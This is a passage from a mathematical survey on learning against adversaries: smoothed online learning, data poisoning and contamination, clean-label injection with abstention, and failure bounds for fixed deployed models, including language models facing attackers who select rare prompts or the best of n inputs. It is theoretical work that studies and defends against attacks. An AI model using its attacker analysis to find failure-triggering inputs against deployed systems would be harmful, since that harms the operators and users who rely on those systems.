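A learner who knew μ would do much better because the 994 points cluster around θ. For any μ, that learner can predict so that each mistake at least halves the gap's probability under μ. After k mistakes, a σ-smooth adversary's next point falls in the gap with probability at most 2^(−k)/σ. Choosing k close to log₂(T/σ) gives about 21 expected mistakes in total, compared with 490 for a learner who does not know μ.

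The limit disappears once σ is 1/T or less, because μ can then be the uniform distribution on the T points the adversary plans to send, which makes every sequence fixed in advance smooth. The adversary can then use ordinary bisection to force T/2 mistakes, so smoothness with a small σ weakens the adversary only if the learner knows μ.

In *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, Chen and Yu (2026) found the same increase in regret for learners that predict numbers and are scored by squared error. Their regret bound is of order √(T·d·(1/σ − 1)) for large T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is now the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. They prove a matching lower bound for linear predictors with at least two coordinates. For these predictors, regret grows like √T for any fixed σ below 1, compared with ln T when σ = 1. Their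 algorithm is even less practical than R-Cover because it runs Hedge on (2T + 1)^T candidates, which is about 17 trillion for ten rounds.

### Gaussian noise on past labels

In October 2026, Voitovych and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for arbitrary labels and unknown μ. It writes labels as −1 and +1 and does the following in round t:

1. For each of the t − 1 past inputs, draw a fresh number G from the standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
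2. Replace the past label Y by Y − G. The sign of the result is the label to fit, and its size is the weight of that example.
3. Call the ERM oracle once to find the rule that best fits these noisy, weighted data.
4. Predict the label that this rule gives to the new input, then discard the noise.

Each past label has about a 16% chance of changing sign, which happens when the noise exceeds 1 in the direction opposite the label. The learner doesn't need μ, σ or T. The method resembles the 2022 algorithms, but it puts the noise on past inputs instead of fake inputs drawn from μ.

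On the alternating labels on which ERM failed, the noise soon makes the learner choose between the two rules almost at random. After n rounds, the real labels sum to either 0 or +1, while the noise sums to a Gaussian with standard deviation √n. When "always 1" is ahead by one, the learner follows it with probability only about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. Summing the excess over 1/2 across 10,000 rounds gives a regret of about 40, compared with 5,000 for ERM. If one rule really were better, its lead would grow in proportion to n and outgrow the noise.

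Proving that the predictions are stable is harder with many rules and many possible inputs. The proof compares the Gaussian learner with a second algorithm, needed only for the analysis, that uses the same noisy labels but spreads its weight over a cover of the class, as Hedge does. The Gaussian learner's score is the best fit that any rule achieves to the noisy labels, and the second algorithm's score is a smoothed version of that maximum. The two scores typically differ by at most order d·ln(T/σ), roughly the logarithm of the cover's size.

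An algorithm's predictions on past inputs are, up to sign, the derivatives of its score with respect to the noise. Stein's lemma, a standard fact about Gaussian variables, expresses the average of these derivatives in terms of the score itself. Since the two algorithms' scores are close, their average predictions are also close. The sum of the squared differences between these averages over all past inputs is at most of order d²·ln²(T/σ), regardless of the number of past inputs.

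But the learner has to predict the next label, not the past ones. Voitovych and colleagues use what they call a surprise lemma, which limits how often a smooth adversary can make a function large on new inputs if it was small on all the earlier ones. Suppose the function for each round is fixed before the input arrives, and its squared values on past inputs add up to at most B. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its sizes on the T new inputs then add up to at most about √(T·B/σ), plus a term of order √(T·d/σ). Setting B to d² gives d·√(T/σ). The second algorithm's own regret is only of order √(T·d/σ), so the comparison between the two algorithms accounts for the extra factor of √d. The full bound is

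regret ≤ C·d·ln²(2T/σ)·√(T/σ)

for some constant C.

For real-valued predictions, the learner averages the results of t separate fits in round t, which takes about 50 million oracle calls over 10,000 rounds. For rich classes, the regret still grows more slowly than T, but faster than when μ is known. If the scale-sensitive dimension grows like α^(−4) as the scale α shrinks, the regret is of order T^0.9/√σ, compared with T^0.75 for known μ.

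According to the paper, the researchers spent July and August working with GPT-5.6 Sol on a different algorithm with regret of order T^(3/4). On September 6, GPT-6 Astra suggested the change to Gaussian noise, and they completed the proof with its help. They say they verified all the mathematical claims independently.

It isn't known whether an efficient algorithm can remove the extra √d. Two special cases are settled up to logarithmic factors. Voitovych and colleagues remove the √d when some rule fits every label. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026) achieve √(T·d) with a similar algorithm when the inputs are i.i.d. and only the labels are adversarial. They analyze the regions where nearly best rules disagree, and their proof depends heavily on independence. These regions can have infinite VC dimension even if the original class has VC dimension 1, so the surprise lemma can't simply replace the independence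 assumption.

### Comparing the bounds

The table compares the bounds for 10,000 rounds and d = 1. It omits constants and all logarithmic factors except the one in the first row.

| Learner | Regret bound | σ = 0.01 | σ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known μ, Hedge on a cover | √(T·d·ln(T/(dσ))) | 370 | 480 |
| Known μ, one oracle call per round (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues) | √(T·d/√σ) | 320 | 3,200 |
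| Unknown μ, R-Cover (Blanchard) | √(T·d/σ) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Unknown μ, one oracle call per round (Voitovych and colleagues) | d·√(T/σ) | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The efficient learner's bound in the second row appears better than Hedge's at σ = 0.01 only because its logarithmic factors are omitted. When μ is unknown, reducing σ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the bound by 100, to 100,000. Regret cannot be that large in 10,000 rounds, so the bound is vacuous. A better analysis could not give a useful bound, because σ is below 1/T and the adversary is effectively unrestricted.

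The figure of 1,000 omits the logarithmic factor that Voitovych and colleagues prove, ln²(2T/σ). This factor is about 210 when σ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, which raises the bound to 210,000. With C = 1, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million rounds. A large spam filter might process that many messages, but the bound would still be uninformative for the first few million. The actual regret may be much lower, since the lower bound for thresholds at σ = 0.01 is only about 490 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

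The difference is larger for high-dimensional inputs. In the earlier example with 100 noisy coordinates and σ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a learner who knows μ still has a meaningful bound over a million rounds, while the general bounds for a learner who doesn't know μ become meaningful only after more than 10¹⁰⁰ rounds.

### Which families of distributions allow learning

These bounds all assume that the adversary can inflate probabilities by at most a fixed factor of 1/σ. Generalized smoothness is the looser condition that Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin study in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*. A family of permitted distributions meets it if there are a base distribution μ and a function ρ such that

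μ′(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A))

for every distribution μ′ in the family and every set A, where ρ never decreases and ρ(x) approaches 0 as x does. A σ-smooth adversary has ρ(x) = x/σ, and the adversary who can raise a probability to its square root has ρ(x) = √x.

Their theorem, from February 2026, says that a family allows learning of every class with finite VC dimension if and only if it is generalized smooth. The "only if" part holds even under a very weak definition of learning, in which some rule fits every label and the learner's error rate only has to approach zero, at a speed that may depend on the adversary. A generalized smooth family also allows regret bounds that hold after a definite number of rounds, so if a family allows weak learning of all these classes, it allows these stronger guarantees too.

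To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a family is not generalized smooth. Then for some ε > 0 there are infinitely many disjoint regions, each with probability at least ε under some distribution in the family. Otherwise, one could build a suitable μ by mixing finitely many of the family's distributions for each of a sequence of shrinking values of ε.

The adversary assigns a different one of these regions to each rational number and considers threshold rules, which label a region 1 if its number is at most r, and 0 otherwise. This class has VC dimension 1. The adversary then uses bisection to hide r. In each round, it takes the midpoint of the interval where r can still lie and chooses a distribution that gives the midpoint's region a probability of at least ε/2. It gives that region whichever label the learner is less likely to predict.

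An input can miss the intended region and land in another, where its label might give the learner information about r. The adversary therefore makes each new interval so narrow that the inputs up to that point fall inside it with probability at most ε/8. The learner then makes at least εT/8 mistakes in expectation over T rounds, so its error rate never approaches zero. With ε = 0.1, this is at least 125 expected mistakes over 10,000 rounds.

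The fragmentation number N(ε) also measures how hard a family is to learn. It is the largest number of disjoint regions that can each receive probability at least ε from some distribution in the family. N(ε) is finite for every ε exactly when the family is generalized smooth. If the adversary is σ-smooth, each region has probability at least σε under μ, so N(ε) is at most 1/(σε), or 1,000 for σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. In a fraction ε of the rounds, the adversary can effectively choose which of the N(ε) regions the input comes from, as if it were playing the worst-case game on N(ε) points.

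For a learner who knows the family, the regret is at most of order

√(T·d·ln(T·N(ε))) + εT

for whichever ε makes this smallest. With T = 10,000, d = 1 and ε = 0.01, a σ-smooth adversary with σ = 0.01 has a fragmentation number of at most 10,000, and the bound is about 530 before constants. The square-root adversary can also reach at most 1/ε² = 10,000 regions, so its bound is the same, although no fixed σ describes it. There is a lower bound that likewise depends on the logarithm of N(ε), for some class of VC dimension at most d.

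A learner who does not know the family can still use R-Cover. For any cutoff x, the adversary behaves like a smooth one with σ around x/ρ(x), except in at most a fraction ρ(x) of rounds, where the analysis assumes the worst case. Choosing the best cutoff for the square-root adversary gives regret of order T^(2/3), or about 880 in 10,000 rounds for d = 1, again without constants and logarithmic factors. For families with large fragmentation numbers, not knowing the family raises the regret bound much more, because the bound then grows like a power of N(ε) instead of its logarithm.

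The same paper shows that generalized smoothness also determines which families allow differentially private learning of every class with finite VC dimension. Differential privacy requires that changing one person's record barely affects the distribution of the learned rule.

The theorem concerns learning every class of finite VC dimension, but a particular class may be learnable under a weaker condition. Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the adversary must draw the first uniformly from the unit interval but can choose the second freely. This family is not generalized smooth, because each value of the second coordinate defines a separate region that the adversary can hit with certainty. Yet if the rules are thresholds on the first coordinate, the learner can ignore the second and treat the inputs as i.i.d. For oblivious adversaries, *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online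 Learning* formalizes this idea by requiring the inequality with ρ only for sets on which two rules in the class disagree.

Linear classifiers are harder to learn, because they can use any combination of coordinates. The same paper proves that linear classifiers are learnable under a family exactly when thresholds along every direction are learnable under it. When this condition holds, a single algorithm learns them without taking the family as input. In the two-coordinate example, the adversary is unrestricted along the second direction, so it can defeat the learner there by bisection.

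## Honest data with adversarial insertions

A smooth adversary influences every input but cannot choose any of them exactly. Another model limits the adversary to some of the inputs, which it chooses freely, and assumes that the rest are honest, meaning independent draws from one distribution μ. For example, a spammer who runs 1% of the accounts that report messages to a spam filter can submit anything through those accounts but has no control over the others.

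### Adding, removing and replacing data

Contamination models let the adversary corrupt a fraction η of a data set. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes three main types. In the first, the adversary can add points of its choice, which security researchers call data poisoning. In the second, it can remove points. In the third and harshest, known as nasty noise or strong contamination, it can replace points with any others it chooses. Other models let the adversary change labels but not inputs.

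The timing of the corruption also matters. An oblivious adversary corrupts the distribution before the data are drawn. When the adversary adds points, this is the model Peter Huber proposed in 1964, in which each data point comes from μ with probability 1 − η and otherwise from a distribution the adversary chooses. An adaptive adversary sees the whole sample before deciding what to corrupt, whereas an adaptive adversary in the prediction game sees only the earlier rounds.

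Blanc and colleagues give an example in which this extra knowledge is decisive. An algorithm flips a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 flips it accepts about 1% of the time, and an oblivious adversary who biases the coin slightly hardly changes that. An adaptive adversary who can change 1% of the flips can count the heads and change at most 50 flips to make the algorithm always accept.

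The remedy is to collect more data than necessary and use a random subsample. If the algorithm collects a million flips and counts heads in a random 10,000 of them, the adversary can still fix the total number of heads. But the count in the subsample typically varies by about 50 in either direction, so it is again a multiple of 100 only about 1% of the time.

Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling works in general against added points, and they conjectured that it works against the other types of corruption too. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the conjecture. Let r be the number of different things the adversary can turn one data point into. If it can only delete points or flip binary labels, r is 2. If it can replace a point with anything, r is the number of possible data points. For an algorithm that uses n points,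 they take a corrupted sample of size m, where m is of order

n⁴·(ln r)²/ε⁴

and run the algorithm on n points chosen at random from it. Whatever result the adversary wants, its best chance of causing it by adaptive corruption of the m points is within ε of its best chance by oblivious corruption of n points.

### Why subsampling works

Some adaptive adversaries produce subsamples that no single oblivious adversary can reproduce, so the obvious proof, which matches each adaptive adversary with one oblivious adversary, fails. Blanc and Valiant show this with a fair coin and η = 1/2. The adaptive adversary changes whichever outcome is rarer, so the sample is all heads or all tails, with equal probability. Two flips from that sample always match, yet each is equally likely to be heads or tails. An oblivious adversary produces independent flips of a single coin, which can't have both properties.

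A random choice between two oblivious adversaries, one that sets every flip to heads and one that sets every flip to tails, reproduces the subsamples exactly. A random choice suffices because if it makes the algorithm fail with some probability, at least one of the oblivious adversaries makes it fail with at least that probability.

To find such a random choice in general, the proof imagines revealing k random points of the corrupted sample. The remaining points then have to meet two conditions:

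- Small groups of them must be nearly independent of one another. A result from statistical physics called the pinning lemma ensures this if k is large, with an error of about n·√(ln r/k).
- They must still look like honest data with a fraction η corrupted. This is true if k is small compared with m, because the revealed points then give little information about the rest. The error is about n·√(k·ln r/m).

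Both errors are about ε when k is about n²·ln r/ε² and m is about n⁴·(ln r)²/ε⁴, which gives the theorem's sample size.

A polynomial increase can still be very large. For n = 100, ε = 0.1 and r = 2, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ points before constants. Some increase is unavoidable, though. Suppose the data are uniform on an unknown set of up to a million values, and the task is to estimate the set's size. Roughly 1,000 draws contain enough repeated values to do this, even if an oblivious adversary removes part of the distribution. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats, and the task then takes around a million draws, ignoring logarithmic factors.

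Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a data set from the adversary doesn't add much robustness. But their theorem only shows that a guarantee against one kind of adversary, either one who sees the data set or one who doesn't, carries over to the other, and both guarantees depend on η. Suppose two rules disagree on inputs with total probability η. An adversary who can change a fraction η of the labels can make data from one rule look exactly like data from the other, so any learner has an error rate of at least η/2 on one of the two rules.

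### Unlimited insertions with correct labels

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues removed the cap on η in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, but they required every label to be correct and let the learner abstain. In their model, clean-label injection, the adversary decides before each round whether to insert an input. If it does, it can choose any input; otherwise, the input is a fresh draw from μ. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, then sees the correct label, which comes from a fixed rule in the class. The learner is never told which inputs were honest.

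Two numbers measure the learner's performance: its mistakes across all rounds and its abstentions on honest inputs. It can abstain on any number of inserted inputs without penalty.

This makes bisection harmless. In the threshold game, a learner can abstain whenever the input lands in the gap where θ can still lie and predict the only possible label elsewhere, so it never makes a mistake. By the same argument as for the cautious learner, the i-th honest input lands in the gap with probability at most 2/i, because the gap has two ends, and insertions can't raise this probability. Over a million rounds, the expected number of honest inputs on which the learner abstains is at most about 28, even if the adversary inserts hundreds of thousands of inputs.

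Abstaining whenever the label is uncertain doesn't work for most classes. Suppose each rule labels the points in one interval 1 and all other points 0, and every label so far has been 0. A new input could be inside a tiny interval that contains none of the earlier inputs, so this learner would abstain on every new input. It should guess 0 instead. If the guess is wrong, the learner has found a point inside the interval, and finding each endpoint is then a threshold problem.

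### Measuring what is still uncertain

For richer classes, the learner needs a general way to decide when to risk a guess. Goel and colleagues used the shattering probability q_k, the probability that the rules consistent with the labels seen so far can label k new draws from μ in every possible way. For thresholds, q₁ is the probability that a draw falls in the gap, and q₂ is zero.

Their learner worked with one value of k at a time, starting at the VC dimension d and moving down. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, instead add up all the shattering probabilities, with weights set by a number β:

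Φ = 1 + β·q₁ + β²·q₂ + … + β^d·q_d

Φ is called a weighted shattering potential. When an input arrives, the learner computes what Φ would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both values are more than three quarters of the current Φ, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that leaves the larger value. After a mistake, it discards every rule that disagrees with the revealed label.

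Every mistake therefore reduces Φ by at least a quarter. Since Φ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and cannot fall below 1 while the correct rule remains, the number of mistakes is at most

d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3)

Honest abstentions are rare for a different reason. If k points can be labeled in every way whichever label the new input has, then all k+1 points can be labeled in every way. For an honest input, the average probability of this is q_(k+1), which has β times the weight of q_k in Φ. So Φ can stay high for both labels with probability at most 2/β, and the expected number of honest abstentions over T rounds is at most 2T/β.

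With d = 10 and β = T = 10⁶, these bounds are about 480 mistakes and two honest abstentions. The 2023 bounds for the same case, d²·ln T and 6d, are about 1,380 and 60. Heinzler's master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs.

In the threshold game, Φ is 1 + βg, where g is the gap's probability under μ. Until g falls below 1/β, the learner always predicts on an input that splits this probability in half. With β = 10⁶, an adversary using bisection can force 20 mistakes. By then the gap has a probability of less than one in a million, so abstaining there rarely affects an honest input. The learner that never guesses makes no mistakes in this game but may abstain on 28 honest inputs.

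### When the honest distribution is unknown

The learner needs μ to calculate shattering probabilities. Estimating them from past inputs doesn't work, because the adversary can distort the estimate. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the adversary inserts many copies of an input that has already appeared. The copies add no information about the correct rule, but they make up a growing share of the past inputs, and each one looks certain because its label is known from the others. The estimated uncertainty therefore falls toward zero, although the real uncertainty hasn't changed.

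The solution is to count uncertain sets of past inputs instead of calculating what fraction are uncertain. A set is uncertain if, for every possible labeling of it, some rule fits that labeling and the actual labels of all the other past inputs. For thresholds, only the nearest input on each side of θ can be uncertain. A set of k inputs has weight β^k, where β is now a small number, and the learner predicts or abstains by the same three-quarters rule as before.

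One more example can raise the total weight by a factor of at most 1 + β, while a mistake cuts it by at least a quarter, so the number of mistakes is at most of order βT. If each past input were moved in turn to the end of the sequence, the learner would abstain on at most about 2d/β of them. The honest inputs come in random order, so the i-th is one of these with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing over all rounds bounds the expected number of abstentions on honest inputs by order (d/β)·ln T. Giving older inputs slightly more weight removes the logarithm.

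Setting β = √(d/T) balances the two kinds of error, mistakes and abstentions on honest inputs, at order √(T·d), which is about 3,200 for d = 10 and a million rounds. With constants included, the bound on mistakes alone is about 21,500, compared with 480 when μ is known. Changing β reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

The earlier paper *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) was the first to cover every class of finite VC dimension, but its balanced rate was of order T^(3/4), ignoring factors that depend on d and ln T. For T = 1,000,000, T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

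The rate √(T·d) is the best possible up to a constant factor. The proof extends Edelman and Goel's argument for d = 1 in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026). The construction uses a tree in which every node has 1,000 children. Each rule assigns the label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root and 0 to all others. The data come in 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block consists of random draws from the children of one node on the correct path, so exactly one of those children has the label 1. One block, chosen at random, is honest, and an oblivious adversary inserts all the others.

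A learner that predicts 0 for every new child makes a mistake whenever the correct child appears. This happens in about 63% of the 1,000 blocks, so it makes about 630 mistakes. If it instead abstains on new children until the correct one appears, it abstains about 430 times per block, including in the honest block. The blocks look alike, so the learner can't choose to predict only in the honest one. A learner that knew μ would recognize the honest block and could abstain in the other 999 without penalty.

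These bounds assume an oblivious adversary, because the proof reorders the honest inputs and an adaptive adversary would respond to a different order with different insertions. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling doesn't help, because it requires a complete data set and this learner must respond to each input as it arrives. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive insertions when μ is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound for classes with additional structure, including linear classifiers, but for p coordinates the bound includes a term of order p⁵·(ln T)⁵. With p = 10 and a million rounds, this term is about 5 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is useless at that length.

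The algorithms are also impractical, since calculating the potential generally takes time exponential in d.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The assumptions fit some problems well. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of speculative execution, in which a processor guesses the outcome of a branch in a program and starts on the next instructions before the actual outcome is available. A wrong guess wastes work, and abstaining means waiting. The correct outcome always becomes available eventually, and a processor that waits on a malicious input does no worse than one that never guesses.

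Content moderation fits less well because its labels come from people, who make mistakes. If a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a mistake, the learner that uses Φ permanently discards the correct rule, and the proof no longer works. Heinzler analyzed noisy labels for thresholds, assuming that every label has the same chance of being flipped at random. The thesis describes this as the first theoretical treatment of clean-label injection with noise, and says the main difficulty is that the learner can't rely on any single label to rule anything out. Labels that an adversary corrupts on purpose would be even harder to handle.

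Even if every label is accurate, there must still be a rule in the class that agrees with all of them, including the labels of inserted inputs. A linear classifier may fit ordinary messages perfectly and still misclassify strange messages that an attacker designs. Such a message affects the learner in the same way as a false label.

Missing labels are less of a problem than wrong ones. A moderation system, for example, may never receive a label for a post it declined to judge. When μ is known, the bounds stay the same, because the learner that uses Φ updates only after mistakes, and it always receives the label after a prediction. When μ is unknown, ignoring the unlabeled inputs would fail, because the learner's decisions would then determine which honest inputs it keeps. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm keeps all the inputs, uses labels only after mistakes and periodically restores the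 rules it has discarded. Against oblivious adversaries, it achieves the same rate, √(T·d), for large T.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that abstaining on an attack carries no penalty. Yu and Blanchard suggest that an abstention could trigger a cautious default policy or a review by a person. A default policy may do very little harm, but reviewers have limited time. If an attacker sends 900,000 of a million inputs, the learner could refer all 900,000 to reviewers and still have a perfect score. Even a small penalty c for every abstention would bring back the worst case. An adversary that uses bisection with random labels makes any prediction wrong half the time, so each round adds an average penalty of at least c or 1/2, whichever is smaller. At c = 0.01, the total penalty for a million inserted inputs would be at least 10,000.

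An operator can't check the abstention guarantee directly either, because it never learns which inputs were honest. Although 480 mistakes in a million rounds is a low rate, the adversary can choose the inputs on which they occur.

### Rejecting inputs in a batch

Abstention against unlimited malicious inputs was first studied for data that arrive all at once. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study a learner that receives labeled training examples from a distribution P and a set of unlabeled test inputs that an adversary may have chosen with full knowledge of the algorithm. The learner sees all the test inputs before labeling any of them, and it can reject some. They prove that, for any class of bounded VC dimension, the learner makes few mistakes on the test set and would reject few inputs drawn from P.

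Seeing all the test inputs at once makes it much easier for the learner to spot those that didn't come from P. Two rules that agree on a large training set will seldom disagree on new draws from P, so if they disagree on many test inputs, those inputs are suspect. The method needs only an ERM oracle, whereas the sequential algorithms have to calculate shattering probabilities or count uncertain sets. Goldwasser and colleagues also give guarantees for the case where no rule fits all the labels. But Goel and colleagues point out that in many applications it is unrealistic to expect the whole test set in advance. A spam filter, for example, has to sort each day's mail as it arrives.

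*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner accept or reject the test set as a whole. The learner must usually accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, and whenever it accepts, its predictions must be accurate. This is a much weaker guarantee for honest users, because the learner may reject everything if the distribution changes at all. The appeal was that deciding once for the whole set might take less computation than deciding separately for each input.

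Without assumptions about the training distribution, it makes no fundamental difference whether a learner rejects whole sets of test inputs or individual ones. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), Patel, Klivans and colleagues show how to turn any efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole sets into an efficient one that rejects individual inputs. Each rejection of a set reveals a slight difference between the training and test inputs, and their method combines many such differences to decide which inputs to reject.

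Earlier work had shown that rejecting individual inputs is computationally intractable for half-spaces, so making one decision about the whole set is intractable too, even if no input lies close to the boundary. The 2020 result is consistent with this because it assumes an ERM oracle, and finding the best half-space can itself be intractable when none fits the data perfectly. A defender with limited computation therefore has to assume something about the distribution of the honest data, even for a class as simple as half-spaces.

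## From a measured failure rate to a bound under a limited attacker

The learners discussed so far correct themselves after mistakes, but many deployed systems do not. An operator trains and tests a model, then runs the same version on every query until the next release. Testing estimates the failure rate p under μ, which is now the distribution of ordinary traffic. Knowing p gives no guarantee against a worst-case adversary. It does give one against a limited attacker, and the strength of that guarantee depends on how the attacker is limited.

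### Attackers who must spread their choices

Let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails, so F has probability p under μ. A σ-smooth attacker can multiply this by at most 1/σ, so for each query

probability of failure ≤ p/σ

With p = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻³. An attacker who knows F can reach this bound by choosing a set that contains F and has probability σ under μ, then drawing from μ restricted to that set. If σ is smaller than p, the attacker can stay inside F and cause a failure every time. Adapting to past results doesn't help, because the system never changes and the limit applies to every query. Over n queries, the expected number of failures is at most np/σ.

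*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* uses a looser condition, which changes the bound from p/σ to ρ(p). Against the square-root adversary, reducing the failure rate p by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by only a factor of ten.

Failures can also differ in severity. Suppose each input has a loss, and the attacker wants the highest expected loss. The best strategy is to put the largest permitted density, 1/σ times that of μ, on the highest-loss inputs, working down until the total probability reaches 1, which happens when those inputs make up a share σ of ordinary traffic. The expected loss per query is therefore the average loss over the worst σ share of ordinary inputs.

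For example, suppose 1% of inputs cause a loss of 50, 9% cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none. The average loss is 0.59. With σ = 0.05, the worst 5% of inputs are all those with loss 50 and some with loss 1, and their average loss is 10.8. With σ = 0.01, the attacker can raise the average loss to 50. If every failure has loss 1 and every success has loss 0, the calculation gives p/σ again, provided σ is at least p.

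In finance, this average is called the conditional value at risk, and investors use it to describe a portfolio's average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) notes that it moves from the ordinary mean to the worst case as the share of cases shrinks. It also appears in distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution in a permitted family.

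Research on distributionally robust optimization is often concerned with minority groups rather than attackers. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) interprets the conditional value at risk as the expected loss of the worst-served group of a given size, and *DORO* (2021) sets that size to the share of the smallest group in the population. The bound p/σ therefore applies to honest users too. If nurses send one in a thousand of a system's queries, their failure rate could be as high as 10⁻³ even when the overall rate is 10⁻⁶.

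### The best of n ordinary inputs

An attacker who takes n ordinary draws and submits the most promising one is, as before, σ-smooth with σ = 1/n, so the probability of a failure is at most np. With 1,000 draws and p = 10⁻⁶, this bound is again 10⁻³.

People who work on language models know the same procedure as best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives its density relative to a single draw. If u is the share of ordinary draws that score no higher than a given one, the density is

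n·u^(n−1)

This is never more than n, as smoothness with σ = 1/n requires. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the ratio (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε for a single item of probability ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1,000, the ratio is about 999.5, so selection can make such an input at most about 1,000 times more likely.

An attacker who picks the best of n draws is slightly weaker than the smoothness bound allows. A 1/n-smooth attacker can always submit something from the top 1/n of ordinary inputs, while n draws all miss this group about 37% of the time when n is large. The best-of-n attacker therefore causes a failure with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million draws and p = 10⁻⁶, this is about 63%, compared with 100% under the smoothness bound.

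To choose the best input, the attacker needs a way to compare inputs before submitting one, such as a private copy of the system. Without a copy, the attacker can submit all n inputs, and the probability of at least one failure is still at most np. But the operator then has n chances to notice the attack instead of one.

### Arbitrary inputs in an honest stream

If an attacker controls a share η of the inputs and can put anything in them, the overall failure rate is at most

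(1 − η)p + η

With η = 1% and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 1%. It counts every inserted input as a failure, so it guarantees nothing about those inputs. In a million queries, the attacker could cause 10,000 failures, while the expected number for honest users is about one. The honest users' failure rate stays at p because the system is fixed and insertions can't change it. A system that is still learning could be misled by them.

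The bound tightens if the inserted inputs must also be smooth. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst expected loss for such a mixture is (1 − η) times the ordinary mean plus η times the conditional value at risk. For failures, this becomes (1 − η)p + ηp/σ. With σ = 10⁻³ and the same η and p, the overall rate is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about a thousandth of the previous bound.

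### Streams that resemble ordinary traffic

The last limit applies to a whole stream of n queries. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose the attacked stream is within distance δ of a stream of n ordinary queries. Ordinary traffic causes at least one failure with probability at most np, so for the attacked stream

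probability of any failure ≤ np + δ

With n = 1,000, p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.011. The attacker may coordinate the queries in any way, as long as the stream as a whole is close to ordinary traffic.

This requirement is strict because even the best possible detector would flag an attacked stream with a probability at most δ higher than its false-alarm rate. An attacker who always inserts one fixed prompt that ordinary users almost never send has a δ close to 1. Small changes to single queries also add up. If an attacker replaces each query with probability 10⁻⁴, the distribution of any one query changes by at most 10⁻⁴, but a stream of 100,000 queries will contain about ten replaced queries.

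The table shows how much each bound improves if the system becomes 1,000 times more reliable.

| Limit on the attacker | Bound | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-smooth, σ = 10⁻³ (per query) | p/σ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Best of 1,000 ordinary inputs (per submission) | np | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% of inputs arbitrary (overall rate) | (1 − η)p + η | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000 queries within δ = 0.01 (any failure) | np + δ | 0.011 | about 0.01 |

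The last two bounds can't fall below η and δ. These numbers describe the attacker, so improving the system won't reduce them.

### Why a small σ matters more for a fixed system

The failure bound multiplies p by 1/σ, whereas in the regret bound of Haghtalab and colleagues for known μ, 1/σ appears only inside a logarithm. The difference is very large if the attacker can send one exact prompt.

If each word of a 20-word prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following the words before it, the prompt has probability 10⁻⁶⁰ under ordinary traffic. An attacker who always sends this prompt is σ-smooth only if σ is 10⁻⁶⁰ or less. For a learner with VC dimension 10 over a million rounds, the regret bound is then about 40,000 before constants, or 4% of the rounds. That is only about three times the bound for σ = 0.01. But for a fixed system with failure rate p = 10⁻⁶, the bound p/σ is 10⁵⁴, which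 is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

To get a bound of 10⁻³, the system would need a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶³. Since the prompt alone has probability 10⁻⁶⁰, the system can meet this only if it doesn't fail on that prompt or on any other that is at least as likely. The bound is therefore a worst-case guarantee for all such prompts.

A fixed system that fails on a prompt keeps failing on it, but a learner receives the correct label after every attempt, so it can stop making the same mistake. This advantage depends on knowing μ, because the general regret bounds for unknown μ are also useless at σ = 10⁻⁶⁰.

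The 20-word prompt can look ordinary, since almost any specific long sentence is this rare. The bound p/σ is therefore useful only if the attacker chooses among broad kinds of input, not exact wordings. An attacker who picks a topic that makes up a thousandth of ordinary traffic, and words each query as ordinary users would, has σ = 10⁻³. This example doesn't establish whether real attackers are limited in this way.

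### Measuring a very small failure rate

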